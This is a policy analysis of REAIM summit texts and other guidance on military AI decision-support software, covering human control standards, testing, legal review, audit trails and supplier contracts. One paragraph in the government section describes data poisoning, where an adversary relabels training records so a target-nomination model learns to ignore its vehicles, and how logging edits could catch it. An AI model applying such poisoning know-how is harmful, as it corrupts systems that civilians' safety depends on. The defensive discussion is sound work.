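The key phrase in paragraph 9(e) of REAIM's Blueprint is "appropriate human involvement". "Involvement" is the weakest noun in this debate, since even someone who only presses the fire button is involved. The paragraph also mentions "human judgement and control over the use of force", but it calls only for "appropriate measures that relate to" them. A training course could fit that wording because it relates to judgement, even though it gives the trainee no control.

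Unlike paragraph 9(e), paragraph 12 of REAIM's Pathways to Action explicitly covers decision support. The endorsers state that such systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, and that the nature and degree of human involvement should depend on the operational context, the function, the system's technical characteristics and capabilities, human factors such as training and fatigue, and the risks and benefits.

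The factors are sensible, and the inclusion of fatigue is welcome, but the paragraph doesn't indicate which way any of them should count. A tired staff could be a reason to add reviewers, to slow the list down or to let the software do more. Benefits could justify a smaller human role whenever speed is valuable, and in war it is valuable most of the time. The paragraph omits the reviewer's access to evidence, though the words "among other factors" leave room for it. The document also never uses the phrase "human control", which the Seoul endorsers had used for nuclear weapons and, less directly, for the use of force.

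Neither text contains the phrase "meaningful human control". However, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the Blueprint on the 2026 summit's website as outlining principles to ensure meaningful human control. The same page lists "appropriate human judgment and control" among the principles from the first two summits, and the ministry may have treated the two phrases as synonyms. Even so, a reader who relied on the website would believe that states had accepted a standard that is not in the text they endorsed.

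### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system, once activated, acts without anyone approving or supervising. A Patriot battery has a human in the loop in manual mode and a human on the loop in auto-fire mode with an operator watching.

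At A Coruña, Admiral General López Calderón called human in the loop a "non-negotiable legal and moral requirement" for the Spanish armed forces. In the sentence before, printed in Revista Española de Defensa, he had explained that individuals must always remain ultimately accountable for what an AI-enabled system does. A commander can be accountable for a weapon that she only supervises, or that she launched an hour ago, so "human in the loop" as he uses it may require much less than approval of every attack. He was also speaking only for Spain's forces. His claim therefore does not contradict paragraph 12 of the summit text, though it sounds much stricter than that paragraph, which lets the human role vary with circumstances.

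Even in its strict sense, "human in the loop" does little to separate good decision support from bad. In decision support, by definition, a person formally makes the decision, so every such system has a human in the loop at that point. The term describes her place in the process, but not what she knows or whether she could refuse.

### The Red Cross on decision support

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people affected by armed conflict, gives far more detail. The annex to its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes 16 preliminary recommendations to users and developers of decision-support systems. They start from the principle that people, not software, must determine whether an attack is lawful.

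The ICRC thinks such systems could help armed forces find civilians, recognise protective emblems and choose weapons that do less incidental harm. It objects to tools that "impair or displace" human decision-making, and its *Frequently asked questions* uses similar wording. The summit text uses only "replace". If an officer still makes the decisions but gradually becomes less willing to question the software, it has impaired her judgement without replacing it. The ICRC's "impair" covers that case better than "replace" does.

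Several of the recommendations turn the principle into conditions that someone could check:

- An interface should not overwhelm its users, and should let them challenge an output by showing how inputs led to it, how much weight each dataset had and how current the data are.
- Users must assess information from all sources reasonably available, and must not rely on the system's output as the sole basis for a legal assessment.
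- Before deciding how to use a system, a force should ask whether to use one at all, and should keep it to tasks and settings for which testers and reviewers have cleared it.
- Nobody may build such tools into nuclear command and control, or let their recommendations feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.
- Authorities that use AI in detention should keep direct contact with the detainees.
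- Users should review how the system performed and how people responded to it, and there should be a way to suspend it until faults are corrected.

The ICRC also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down at certain points to give people time to think. It says armed forces "must" consult other sources but only "should consider" how to preserve tactical patience, so even the ICRC leaves commanders to decide how much time to allow.

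### An analyst with 72 seconds

Suppose an analyst at the headquarters with 2,000 nominations a day has 72 seconds to decide about the truck. Her screen shows a label, a score, a position on a map and two buttons. She cannot open the drone footage or find out whose phone was nearby.

The analyst is in the loop, so the strict reading of López Calderón's phrase is satisfied. Of the requirements Article 36 set out in 2013, she meets the one for positive action and may well meet the one for accountability, but she lacks the required information. This is arguably worse than having no analyst, because she can be blamed for an error she had no way to find. Whether the tracking condition is met depends on the rest of the chain. If another team checks the footage and can stop the strike when it has doubts, the headquarters may respond to the right reasons, but without her help.

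The flexible standards give less certain answers. A headquarters could defend her role as "appropriate" by pointing to the urgency of the operation and the software's accuracy in tests. An opponent could point to fatigue and the risk to civilians, and both could rely on paragraph 12. The phrase "support, not replace" is more useful. Her judgement has nothing to work on except the software's own conclusion, so it is hard to see what the software could be supporting. The ICRC reaches the same conclusion more directly, describing someone who launches an attack based on the output alone as a "human rubber stamp".

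### A commander who approves a class of targets

Suppose that at six in the evening a commander approves attacks on any military supply truck using a certain road before dawn. Through the night, the software matches vehicles to that description and sends each match straight to an armed drone.

She has made a real decision and may have thought hard about it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN expert group has asked whether people can sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, before a system selects and engages its target. Türkiye's reading and the American phrase would both allow this. If crews launched the drones on each match without checking further, humans would have no greater role, though a headquarters might still describe the software as decision support.

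Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several targets, but it worries that autonomy will broaden the meaning of "attack" until a single approval covers a whole night or a whole front, where each strike would once have required its own legal judgement. Approving "trucks on this road until dawn" falls somewhere between approving one attack and approving a campaign. It would be closer to one attack if the approval covered a shorter stretch of road or a shorter period, or if the drone had to report back after each strike.

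The type of target matters as much as the hours. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A supply truck can change in the same way between dusk and dawn. Unless the drone can detect that change or a person looks again, the commander's approval cannot account for it, and the tracking condition fails for trucks, though it might not for radars.

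### A forecast without a target

In the last case, the software does not recommend an attack. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the enemy will cross a river within two days, so a general moves a brigade to the riverbank. The enemy's analysts see the brigade and conclude that an offensive is coming.

A person signed the order, so there is again a human in the loop. "Meaningful human control over individual attacks" does not apply, because there has been no attack. Most of the ICRC's recommendations concern the use of force and detention, but its guiding principle covers any decision that puts life, liberty or dignity at risk, which arguably includes a move that could start a battle. The summit wording clearly covers this case, since paragraph 9(e) applies to the use of AI anywhere in the military domain and paragraph 12 applies to decision support of every kind.

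Extending human control to forecasts is valuable because they may do great harm. States told the secretary-general that military AI could leave less time for decisions, increase the risk of miscalculation and lower the threshold for using force, according to the UN's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). Researchers at the Asser Institute want the debate to include threat analysis and its effects on the law governing when states may use force.

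It is less clear what control would mean here. The general cannot check a prediction by sending a drone to look, as the officer could with the truck. If the enemy stays on its side of the river, she won't know whether the brigade deterred an attack or none was coming. She could still ask for the evidence behind the 70 per cent, other explanations for the enemy's movements, and a response that looks less like an offensive. Paragraph 12 does not call for such information or alternatives.

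### Flexible wording or fixed minimums?

The best argument for "appropriate" is that it has to cover very different situations. A gun that protects a ship from an incoming missile has seconds to fire, so a compulsory ten-minute review would leave the ship undefended, but ten minutes might be far too little time to review a strike on an apartment block. In the secretary-general's report, states called for an approach that is flexible, realistic and able to adapt as the technology advances, and the Blueprint contains a similar call. More human involvement also doesn't always improve a decision, since exhausted people misidentify trucks too. The word also allows states that disagree about autonomous weapons to sign the same text.

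One objection to requiring "appropriate" human control is that the armed force itself usually decides what is appropriate, and it is under pressure to go faster. Human Rights Watch warns in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that the standard of civilian protection may gradually decline as states accept less human judgement and let probabilities replace legal assessment. A word like "appropriate" would not expose this decline, because each reduction could seem reasonable compared with the one before it.

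Supporters of fixed minimums want some conditions to apply in every context. In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC urged states to keep the specific measures on human control in the draft on autonomous weapons, warning that their level of detail "must not be lost". Human Rights Watch also wanted the group to retain the ability to deactivate a system and assurances that only a human can change its target and mission parameters. On decision support, Guyot and Moyes (2026) go further in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for Article 36, calling on states to halt AI-driven target recommendations until rules prevent such systems from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. The ICRC objects to using the output as the *sole* basis, so its standard might be met, but not theirs, if an analyst glances at one photograph before accepting the software's list.

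Opponents can answer that minimums invite box-ticking. If the rule is five minutes, a headquarters will record five minutes, and the enemy may learn to exploit the pause. This is a good objection to a fixed time, since nobody has derived one from evidence and any single number would be wrong for most targets. The objection is weaker against a minimum standard of information. "No approval without at least one source independent of the software" works equally well for a radar station and an apartment block, takes little time when the evidence is at hand, and leaves a record that an inspector can check. Missile defence would need an exception, but states could limit it to weapons that fire at incoming munitions.

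The three cases suggest that states could keep the broad wording of paragraph 12 for every use of analytics, including forecasts, and add firm minimum requirements where software contributes to an attack. Information for the reviewer should be the priority among these requirements. The time allowed for review could remain flexible, as long as reviewers can get more when they need it.

Human control depends on a power to refuse, which is the hardest minimum requirement to put into a rule. Every analyst has a "reject" button, but she may have to justify each rejection to a superior while approvals go through without comment. A rule could demand reasons for both, or for neither. It could also settle whether a nomination lapses or goes ahead if the analyst hasn't answered when the 72 seconds run out. If it goes ahead, she is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", because her approval isn't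 required.

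## What are governments asked to do?

Paragraphs 13 to 21 of REAIM's Pathways to Action cover governments' work on military AI, from development to daily use. They rarely name the office responsible for a task, so a defence ministry buying software that nominates targets would have to divide the tasks among its buyers, test engineers, lawyers and commanders.

### Before the software reaches a headquarters

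Under paragraph 13, relevant personnel should take part in developing and testing a system. A targeting officer who worked with the developers might notice that the screen showed a label and a score but no footage, the defect that left the analyst with nothing to judge in the 72 seconds available. Developers can correct such a fault much more easily in a prototype than after units have built their routines around it.

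The same paragraph covers training for operators and the chain of command, including a period of familiarisation before operational use. Instructors could slip false nominations into an exercise and count how many each officer approved. *Benchmark I*, Afina and Mannsperger's report on a conference that UNIDIR held in March 2025, describes simulations run by the Dutch defence ministry in which staff compare decisions they made alone with those they made with AI assistance. The ministry wanted to win over officers who rely on experience and seniority, but the same comparison could also show where officers make mistakes by following the software.

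The risk assessment in paragraph 14 should come before deployment and cover legal, humanitarian and operational risks. Lawyers, operators and someone who knows the area could ask which civilian vehicles resemble supply trucks, and what the software does when the phone network fails. Their answers would also help test engineers, who can only measure errors that someone has thought to look for.

Paragraph 17 is about protecting data. An adversary who gained access to the training records could relabel its own supply trucks as bakery vans, and the next version of the model might learn to ignore them. Engineers call this data poisoning. A representative of Spain's National Cryptologic Centre warned at A Coruña that it can lead to false intelligence, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Ermert's (2026) article for the German technology site heise online. The ministry's cyber-security staff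 could catch the change by logging every edit and comparing the records with a protected copy. They would first need to know what data the ministry holds, which is a large job. Afina and Mannsperger report that, in the Dutch experience, data governance takes roughly 80 per cent of the effort of getting an AI system to work.

### When accuracy falls from 95 to 80 per cent

Paragraph 15 covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In practice, engineers who do not work for the developer would run the software on cases with known answers and compare the results with a stated requirement.

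Suppose testers find that 95 per cent of the tool's nominations are correct on open farmland. The ministry should expect about 25 errors in the next 500 nominations from similar terrain. The army then moves to a district of small towns, where water tankers, removal vans and bread trucks share the roads with military traffic. If accuracy falls to 80 per cent there, 500 nominations will contain about 100 errors, even though the software is unchanged and its certificate still shows 95 per cent.

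Average accuracy can hide the fall in one area. If 400 of the 500 nominations come from farmland and 100 from the towns, each group should contain about 20 errors, so overall accuracy would be about 92 per cent. A commander who saw only that figure would notice a slight decline, even though about one in five nominations from the towns would be wrong.

This is the reason to associate systems with the "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated" in paragraph 15. An approval for this tool could list the terrain, season, sensors, target types and software version, and lapse when any of them changed. The new test need not take long. If staff checked 50 randomly chosen nominations from the towns against independent evidence, they should find about 10 errors, compared with two or three if the tool were still right 95 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, a sample of 50 would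 contain ten or more errors less than once in a thousand tries.

Under paragraph 14, governments should likewise update risk assessments regularly as systems, operating environments and threats change. "Regularly" is too vague for a busy headquarters. If the software makes 2,000 nominations a day, an annual update would come long after the first hundred errors. A move to new terrain should itself prompt an update.

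These percentages are invented, and "correct" means only that a nominated vehicle matches its label. The calculation leaves out the military vehicles that the software missed and the work of reviewers, who may catch many of the errors before a strike. If reviewers catch four in five errors on either terrain, 5 still get through on farmland and 20 in the towns.

Testing is harder in practice than in the example. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, that AI systems are hard to evaluate with traditional methods, and that the battlefield has in effect become a testing ground. A force under attack can't halt in every new district while engineers assemble a dataset. But it could run the software there for a few days without acting on its nominations, and compare them with what its analysts find by other means.

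### Is target-nomination software a weapon, means or method of warfare?

Paragraph 16 calls for legal reviews. Their main treaty basis is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this duty is one of the few in humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

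While negotiating the Protocol, some states proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons. Too few others supported it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, so each state reviews its own weapons. Some states, including the United States, have never ratified the Protocol. It is unsettled whether customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they join, requires them to conduct such reviews. The United States conducts them under its own rules.

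The Protocol defines none of the three terms. Broadly, lawyers use "weapon" for a device that injures or destroys, "means" for weapons and the equipment that goes with them, and "method" for the way a force fights. A missile is clearly a weapon, but a program that produces a list of trucks is harder to classify.

One can argue that an analytics tool that produces a list needs no legal review because it harms nobody until a person acts on the list. Maps, binoculars and spreadsheets also inform attacks, and ministries do not legally review every new spreadsheet. A small legal office that tried to review all military software would have less time to review missiles.

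But nomination software, unlike a map, determines which of several thousand vehicles an officer will see. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as a process in which operational, legal and other criteria narrow a pool of candidates in stages. The paper is about autonomous weapons, but nomination software does part of the same narrowing even if a person approves the final step, so a force that adopts it has arguably adopted a new method of choosing what to attack.

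This second argument is convincing for tools that nominate targets, but not for military analytics as a whole. A ministry could ask whether a tool's output can determine what its forces attack or how they attack it. That test would cover nominating the truck and choosing the munition, but not forecasting engine wear or, probably, predicting that an enemy will cross a river.

At A Coruña, states left open whether AI tools that nominate targets must be reviewed. Paragraph 16 refers to weapons, means and methods "enabled by AI" and ties reviews to each state's existing obligations, laws and procedures. A government that regards its nomination tool as ordinary intelligence software can therefore skip the review without departing from the text.

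If the ministry reviews the tool, its lawyers could approve it with conditions. For example, they could clear it for farmland, but for towns only where a second source confirms each nomination. Buchan argues that reviews can help inform commanders how to use complex technologies lawfully. Such conditions would do this if they reached the headquarters along with the software.

Software updates complicate the timing of legal reviews. Lawyers can review a rifle once and expect the next thousand to behave the same way, but a new model or new training data may make software behave in ways they have not reviewed. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks to cyber weapons, which also change over time, for guidance on which AI tools should be reviewed and when a learning tool should be reviewed again. For the nomination tool, the simplest arrangement would be to send the lawyers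 every new test result that falls outside the limits they approved.

### Once the software is in use

Paragraph 18 covers audit trails, documentation and incident reports. GC REAIM describes in more detail what a trail should contain, including the training data, the model's settings, software patches, outputs and the points where people intervened. An inspector could use these records to discover that an officer had approved 40 nominations in ten minutes, or that errors began the day after an update. System administrators would keep the trail, but somebody outside the command should read it, because a headquarters has little reason to look for its own lapses.

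Operational commanders and their staffs would write the procedures in paragraph 19, which extend to doctrine, rules of engagement and the design of the interface. A force could use them to forbid units to treat items flagged for a second look as a list of targets, and to decide what happens to a nomination that nobody has answered. Doctrine can lag behind use. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, includes five draft procedures on AI targeting for units because the formal doctrine process has not yet released its own.

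Paragraph 20 concerns who is responsible for what. Several people contributed to the truck's nomination, including the engineer who released the update, the staff officer who set the cut-off score and the officer who approved the strike. Without a written division of responsibility, each could honestly say that another was responsible. Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, told the summit that the rule requiring a human to trigger the weapon no longer holds even for conventional systems. In Ermert's account, the answer is to define responsibility clearly across the chain of command and the system's life cycle. Investigators would then need the digital forensics and after-action reviews that paragraph 20 suggests governments consider.

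The national focal point in paragraph 21, for example a chief responsible AI officer, could catch failures that no single office would notice. The army may have moved the tool to the towns without telling the engineers who tested it, and the lawyers may not know about the latest update. An official who receives papers from all three groups could notice these gaps. The paragraph does not specify whether the official would also have the power to stop the software.

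### Information, visits and crisis lines

Paragraphs 22 to 24 cover relations between states. The first step is a shared understanding of what AI functions and capabilities are. If one government classifies its nomination software as "intelligence" and another as "targeting", the second will learn little about the first by exchanging targeting policies.

Paragraph 23 then lists voluntary confidence-building measures. States could share policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review and risk assessment. They could hold seminars and table-top exercises, explore visits to facilities or centres of excellence, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Information-sharing and visits apply only where "consistent with national security".

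The exception that lets governments withhold information has a sound purpose. A state that revealed which signals its software uses to recognise a missile launcher would show its enemies what to hide. It has much less reason to conceal the questions its lawyers ask or how often it repeats a risk assessment. The text lets each government decide what to withhold and does not require it to give reasons.

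A crisis line could matter most in cases like the river crossing, where one side's forecast moves a brigade and the other side prepares for an attack. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026), a policy brief for the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, recommends points of contact, agreed procedures and ways to distinguish accident, malfunction and deliberate action. Argüello thinks none of this requires full trust. The weakness is that a government could also use "the software malfunctioned" as an excuse for a deliberate attack, so the other side would want evidence. Audit trails could provide it if the government were willing to show them.

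Defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations committed their countries in February 2025 to sharing information and best practices on defence AI, Afina and Mannsperger report. Argüello suggests that states begin such exchanges with non-sensitive subjects, such as simulated incidents and peer review of national frameworks.

Paragraph 24 is about capacity-building, which for most countries will mean learning to buy military AI well. Argüello expects most to buy or license it, and warns that they may become dependent on their suppliers. She says a state should check before buying, among other things, who can update the system remotely, where its data go, and whether the state may audit it or end the contract. She thinks a state should be able to evaluate and supervise such systems before anyone helps it acquire sensitive ones.

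According to Afina and Mannsperger, Singapore's officials instead criticise training that covers only risk, because it leaves states poorly placed to judge for themselves what the technology offers. The two positions are compatible if trainers teach officials how to test a product and let them draw their own conclusions. The technology cooperation mentioned in the paragraph will be harder to achieve, since Beijing regards other countries' export controls as an attempt to contain its development.

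### Rules in Spain, Britain and the United States

Admiral General López Calderón said in the speech printed in Revista Española de Defensa that Spain has adopted and expanded NATO's principles of responsible use. He listed legality, responsibility, accountability, explainability, traceability, reliability, governance and the mitigation of unintended bias, and called the principles mandatory for any system using AI within the alliance. This language is firmer than anything in the Pathways to Action. But even a mandatory principle of reliability does not specify whether 95 per cent is good enough for a nomination tool or 80 per cent is too low, and an official needs both a figure and a test before she can reject a system.

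Britain's defence ministry issued the directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936) in 2024. GC REAIM refers readers to the directive's sections on auditability, traceability and assurance to explain how a ministry can audit AI. JSP 936 does not tie its rules to a fixed sequence of development stages. This could suit software that changes every few weeks, because developers never reach a point where testing is finished.

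The United States has detailed rules but has recently prioritized speed over several of them. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, a weapon with autonomous functions must have performed reliably in realistic conditions, and any AI in it must be consistent with the Department of Defense's ethical principles and its Responsible AI strategy. The directive covers weapon systems, so it is unclear how far it applies to a separate program that only nominates targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software-driven chain from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right.

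In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy. Under the strategy, a primary criterion for future purchases is the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that barriers in testing and evaluation, among other areas, "are now treated as operational risks", in remarks published in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Defense One (2026) reported that one section of the strategy redefines "Responsible AI" under a heading that dismisses "utopian idealism".

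Moving quickly can be justified, because slow approval may leave soldiers without protection and repeating a test may yield no new information. A separate memorandum on counter-drone weapons, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, shows how a ministry can save time while keeping approvals tied to tested uses. The armed services are not to repeat a weapon's safety review for the same set-up and purpose unless a significant change brings a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The 30-day goal for new models is harder to reconcile with paragraph 15, because a new model is the kind of change that makes an old test result unreliable.

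On 5 June a presidential memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee also put a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defence bill. The directive already contains that phrase, but the secretary would not be able to remove the requirement if it became law.

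### What outsiders can check

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon was carrying out its Responsible AI guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, records 378 reported uses of AI across the department. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

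The auditors also surveyed officials on ten projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which come from a memo and are not binding. Still, the findings show that the existence of an office proves little, since a government could satisfy paragraph 21 with a division that has seven of its ten positions unfilled.

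Without an auditor's access, an outsider would see much less:

| Step in the Pathways to Action | What a government could show the public | What would probably stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Training (13) | Course outlines and required hours | How officers perform in exercises |
| Risk assessment (14) | The method and the events that prompt an update | The assessment of a particular tool |
| Testing (15) | National standards | Error rates and where engineers measured them |
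| Legal review (16) | The procedure and the kinds of software it covers | The lawyers' conclusions |
| Data protection (17) | General security standards | Breaches and altered records |
| Audit trails (18) | The list of events that units must record | The records |
| Procedures and command (19, 20) | Unclassified doctrine | Rules of engagement and actual review times |
| Focal point (21) | The official's name, powers, staff and budget | Warnings that commanders ignored |

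The middle column mostly shows whether a government has rules. To learn whether anyone follows them, a country needs an audit office or a parliamentary committee that is allowed to read classified files and publish a summary. Some figures would reveal little secret information, such as how many AI tools the lawyers reviewed in a year and how many they restricted or rejected.

### What GC REAIM would add

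GC REAIM's guidance for states is considerably more demanding. The commissioners want governments to publish national strategies and testing standards, and to test military AI as robustly as other safety-critical systems, with more frequent tests for systems that learn in use. They think weapons reviews alone may not be enough, so they also propose evaluating ethical, legal and operational risks before deployment and conducting legal audits afterwards to take account of new treaties and case law. Both the evaluations and the audits would apply even to a nomination tool that avoided Article 36 review on a technicality.

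They also ask armed forces to act when something looks wrong. If the software produced unexpected results in the towns, the force should find out whether the unit was using it as doctrine intended, and reconsider whether to deploy it there at all. The system should be able to alert its operators to unexpected situations that may threaten the lives of protected persons. Operators should have a secure channel for reporting misuse or malfunction, which would help an analyst who doubts the list but does not want to tell the superior who is counting her approvals. Forces should also plan how to retire a system, including what happens to its data.

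The commissioners propose that states set up an international repository of AI incidents and a cycle of self-assessment and peer review through which they could compare their progress. Their boldest proposal is a legally binding agreement to prevent military AI incidents, with some transparency in peacetime. They point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft after a series of accidents.

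The precedent is encouraging because the two governments agreed on how their captains should behave even though they did not trust each other. It is limited because both crews see a near-collision between warships, whereas a government may never learn that a faulty forecast brought its neighbour's brigade to the river. An agreement on AI incidents would therefore have to oblige states to report errors that only they can see.

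## What are companies asked to do?

The company that builds nomination software knows what data the model learned from, where it failed in tests and what the screen could show but doesn't. A ministry can't control the software well without that knowledge. Yet REAIM's Pathways to Action asks very little of such a company directly.

Four paragraphs cover industry, academia and civil society. A software firm could support three of them, paragraphs 25, 26 and 28, without changing its product. In paragraph 25 the endorsing governments support joint initiatives and basic research, including research into how AI models reach their outputs and how well they withstand unusual inputs. In paragraph 26 the governments plan to make the three REAIM documents better known in their own industries, and in paragraph 28 they ask future summit hosts to strengthen links with industry and turn principles into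 practical guidance.

In paragraph 27, which is more directly about the product, the endorsers invite industry and others to address design challenges in user interfaces and human-machine interaction "proactively". This is a sensible focus, because a designer decided that the analyst with 72 seconds would see a label, a score, a map position and two buttons. The designer could have put the drone footage beside the label, shown the age of the phone record, or made rejecting a nomination as quick as approving one. But the paragraph contains no standard for a good interface. Read literally, it also has companies inviting industry to work on the problem, because industry is among the stakeholders addressed in paragraph 7.

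Paragraph 15 is meant for governments but may affect companies more. The endorsers want testing requirements in "procurement processes", the rules by which a ministry chooses, buys and accepts equipment. A ministry that follows this advice can require its suppliers to do what the summit only encouraged.

### Guidance written for industry

GC REAIM gives companies a larger role. The commissioners wrote their specific guidance for both states and industry, and they want developers to build in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage. For nomination software, that stage comes before any ministry signs a contract, when a few engineers decide what counts as a "military supply vehicle" and whether the program will record its reasons. Suppliers also have to provide much of what the commissioners want armed forces to keep in an audit trail, such as the training data and the model's settings.

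The organisations that GC REAIM thanks for commenting on its draft include ministries of six governments, the ICRC and the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups. None of them is a company that develops AI or weapons, though companies may have contributed at the commission's meetings. Readers can't tell from the report whether developers think they could follow its guidance.

UNIDIR is trying to involve companies earlier. At A Coruña it launched a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour with the UN human rights office, according to UNIDIR (2026). Before the launch, the two bodies held a closed meeting with companies attending the summit and with three collaborators on the framework, Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Topics included how customers might misuse products and where testing falls short. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry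 Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the framework as a voluntary guideline.

The code was still unfinished at the February launch. UNIDIR was looking for collaborators, and assured them that taking part implied neither endorsement nor a binding commitment. In October its director, Robin Geiss, announced a week of consultations with defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The guidelines are to cover the design and development stage, according to WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026). The following week UNIDIR published Khotcholava's commentary *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026), which argues that a shared framework is vital for states because companies make the important design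 choices long before deployment.

Including subcontractors and investors is useful because the firm that labels the training images may never meet the ministry, and an investor can press a start-up to sell before it has finished testing. Closed meetings may also help companies to speak frankly about faults. But a code written with companies may cover only what they already do. Microsoft, for example, collaborates on the framework and helps to fund the UNIDIR programme that ran the 2025 regional consultations. That is a good reason to publish drafts and the comments on them, though it doesn't show that the company has softened the code.

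### From a principle to a contract

A government doesn't have to wait for an industry code. When a supplier accepts a requirement in return for payment, the requirement becomes a duty, and the ministry can refuse delivery, withhold money or end the contract if the supplier fails to meet it. The ministry buying the nomination tool could use five terms, each based on a paragraph of the Pathways to Action:

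| Term | What the two sides would agree | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Test evidence | The supplier hands over its results for each terrain and sensor, and the tool must pass the ministry's own test before final payment | 15 |
| Access to logs | The ministry receives complete records in a form its inspectors can read | 18 |
| Limits on use | The contract lists the uses that testers have cleared, and any other use requires a new test | 15 |
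| Update approval | The supplier sends each new version to a test copy and installs it only with written consent | 14, 15 |
| Incident reporting | Each side reports serious faults to the other within a fixed number of days | 18 |

The first term is enforceable only if it includes a number. The ministry could, for example, test 200 nominations from farmland and 200 from towns, and require at least 180 correct in each group. A tool that is right 95 per cent of the time should get about 190 right in a group and would almost always pass, while one that is right 80 per cent of the time should get about 160 right and would almost never pass. The software in the earlier example would therefore pass on farmland and fail in the towns.

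Access to logs matters most when the software runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier may hold the only complete record of who approved what. The ministry also has reason to limit the supplier's access, since logs show which targets its forces look for. It could keep the full record and give the supplier only the extracts needed to find a fault.

Requiring approval for updates can delay repairs. If the supplier finds a security hole, the ministry won't want to wait for 400 test nominations before closing it. The contract could let the supplier install urgent security fixes immediately if they don't change the model, and require a test for all other updates.

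Incident reporting is especially valuable for a small country. A supplier with five customers may learn from one army that its model confuses water tankers with fuel trucks, and the other four will not know unless the supplier tells them. Some legislators also want to make reporting a legal duty. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a US Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon.

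Contracts offer civilians limited protection. They bind only the parties, who usually keep them secret. A ministry in a hurry can waive a term, and the civilians it was meant to protect cannot insist on it.

### Which safeguards would buyers choose?

UNIDIR put such choices to officials and experts during five regional consultations in 2025. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened them between May and December in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, and France, Pakistan and Kenya each co-hosted one. Afina's summary report, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, records that most states expected to buy military AI from abroad. Participants wanted an international guideline on what to ask suppliers about tests, data sources and synthetic (artificially generated) training data. Many governments lack the staff to check these details on their own.

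In a table-top exercise at each meeting, participants played officials of a state in an escalating conflict. The officials had two months to buy three products: an electronic warfare system, a swarm of uncrewed surveillance vehicles, and decision-support software to help commanders make decisions, including on the use of force. UNIDIR gave participants a list of ten possible safeguards, and each participant voted for their top three safeguards for each product.

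Because attendance differed, Afina converted the votes into shares that add up to 100 per cent for each product in each region. If everyone in a region used all three votes, a safeguard that everybody chose would receive a third of the total, and one that 60 per cent of the participants chose would receive 20 per cent. Random voting would give each safeguard about a tenth.

| Product | Safeguards with consistently high support |
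|---|---|
| Electronic warfare | Information from before deployment; the buyer's full control of maintenance; the supplier's responsibility for lasting reliability |
| Surveillance swarm | Lasting reliability; regular performance reviews; information from before deployment |
| Decision support | Regular legal reviews; information from before deployment; lasting reliability |

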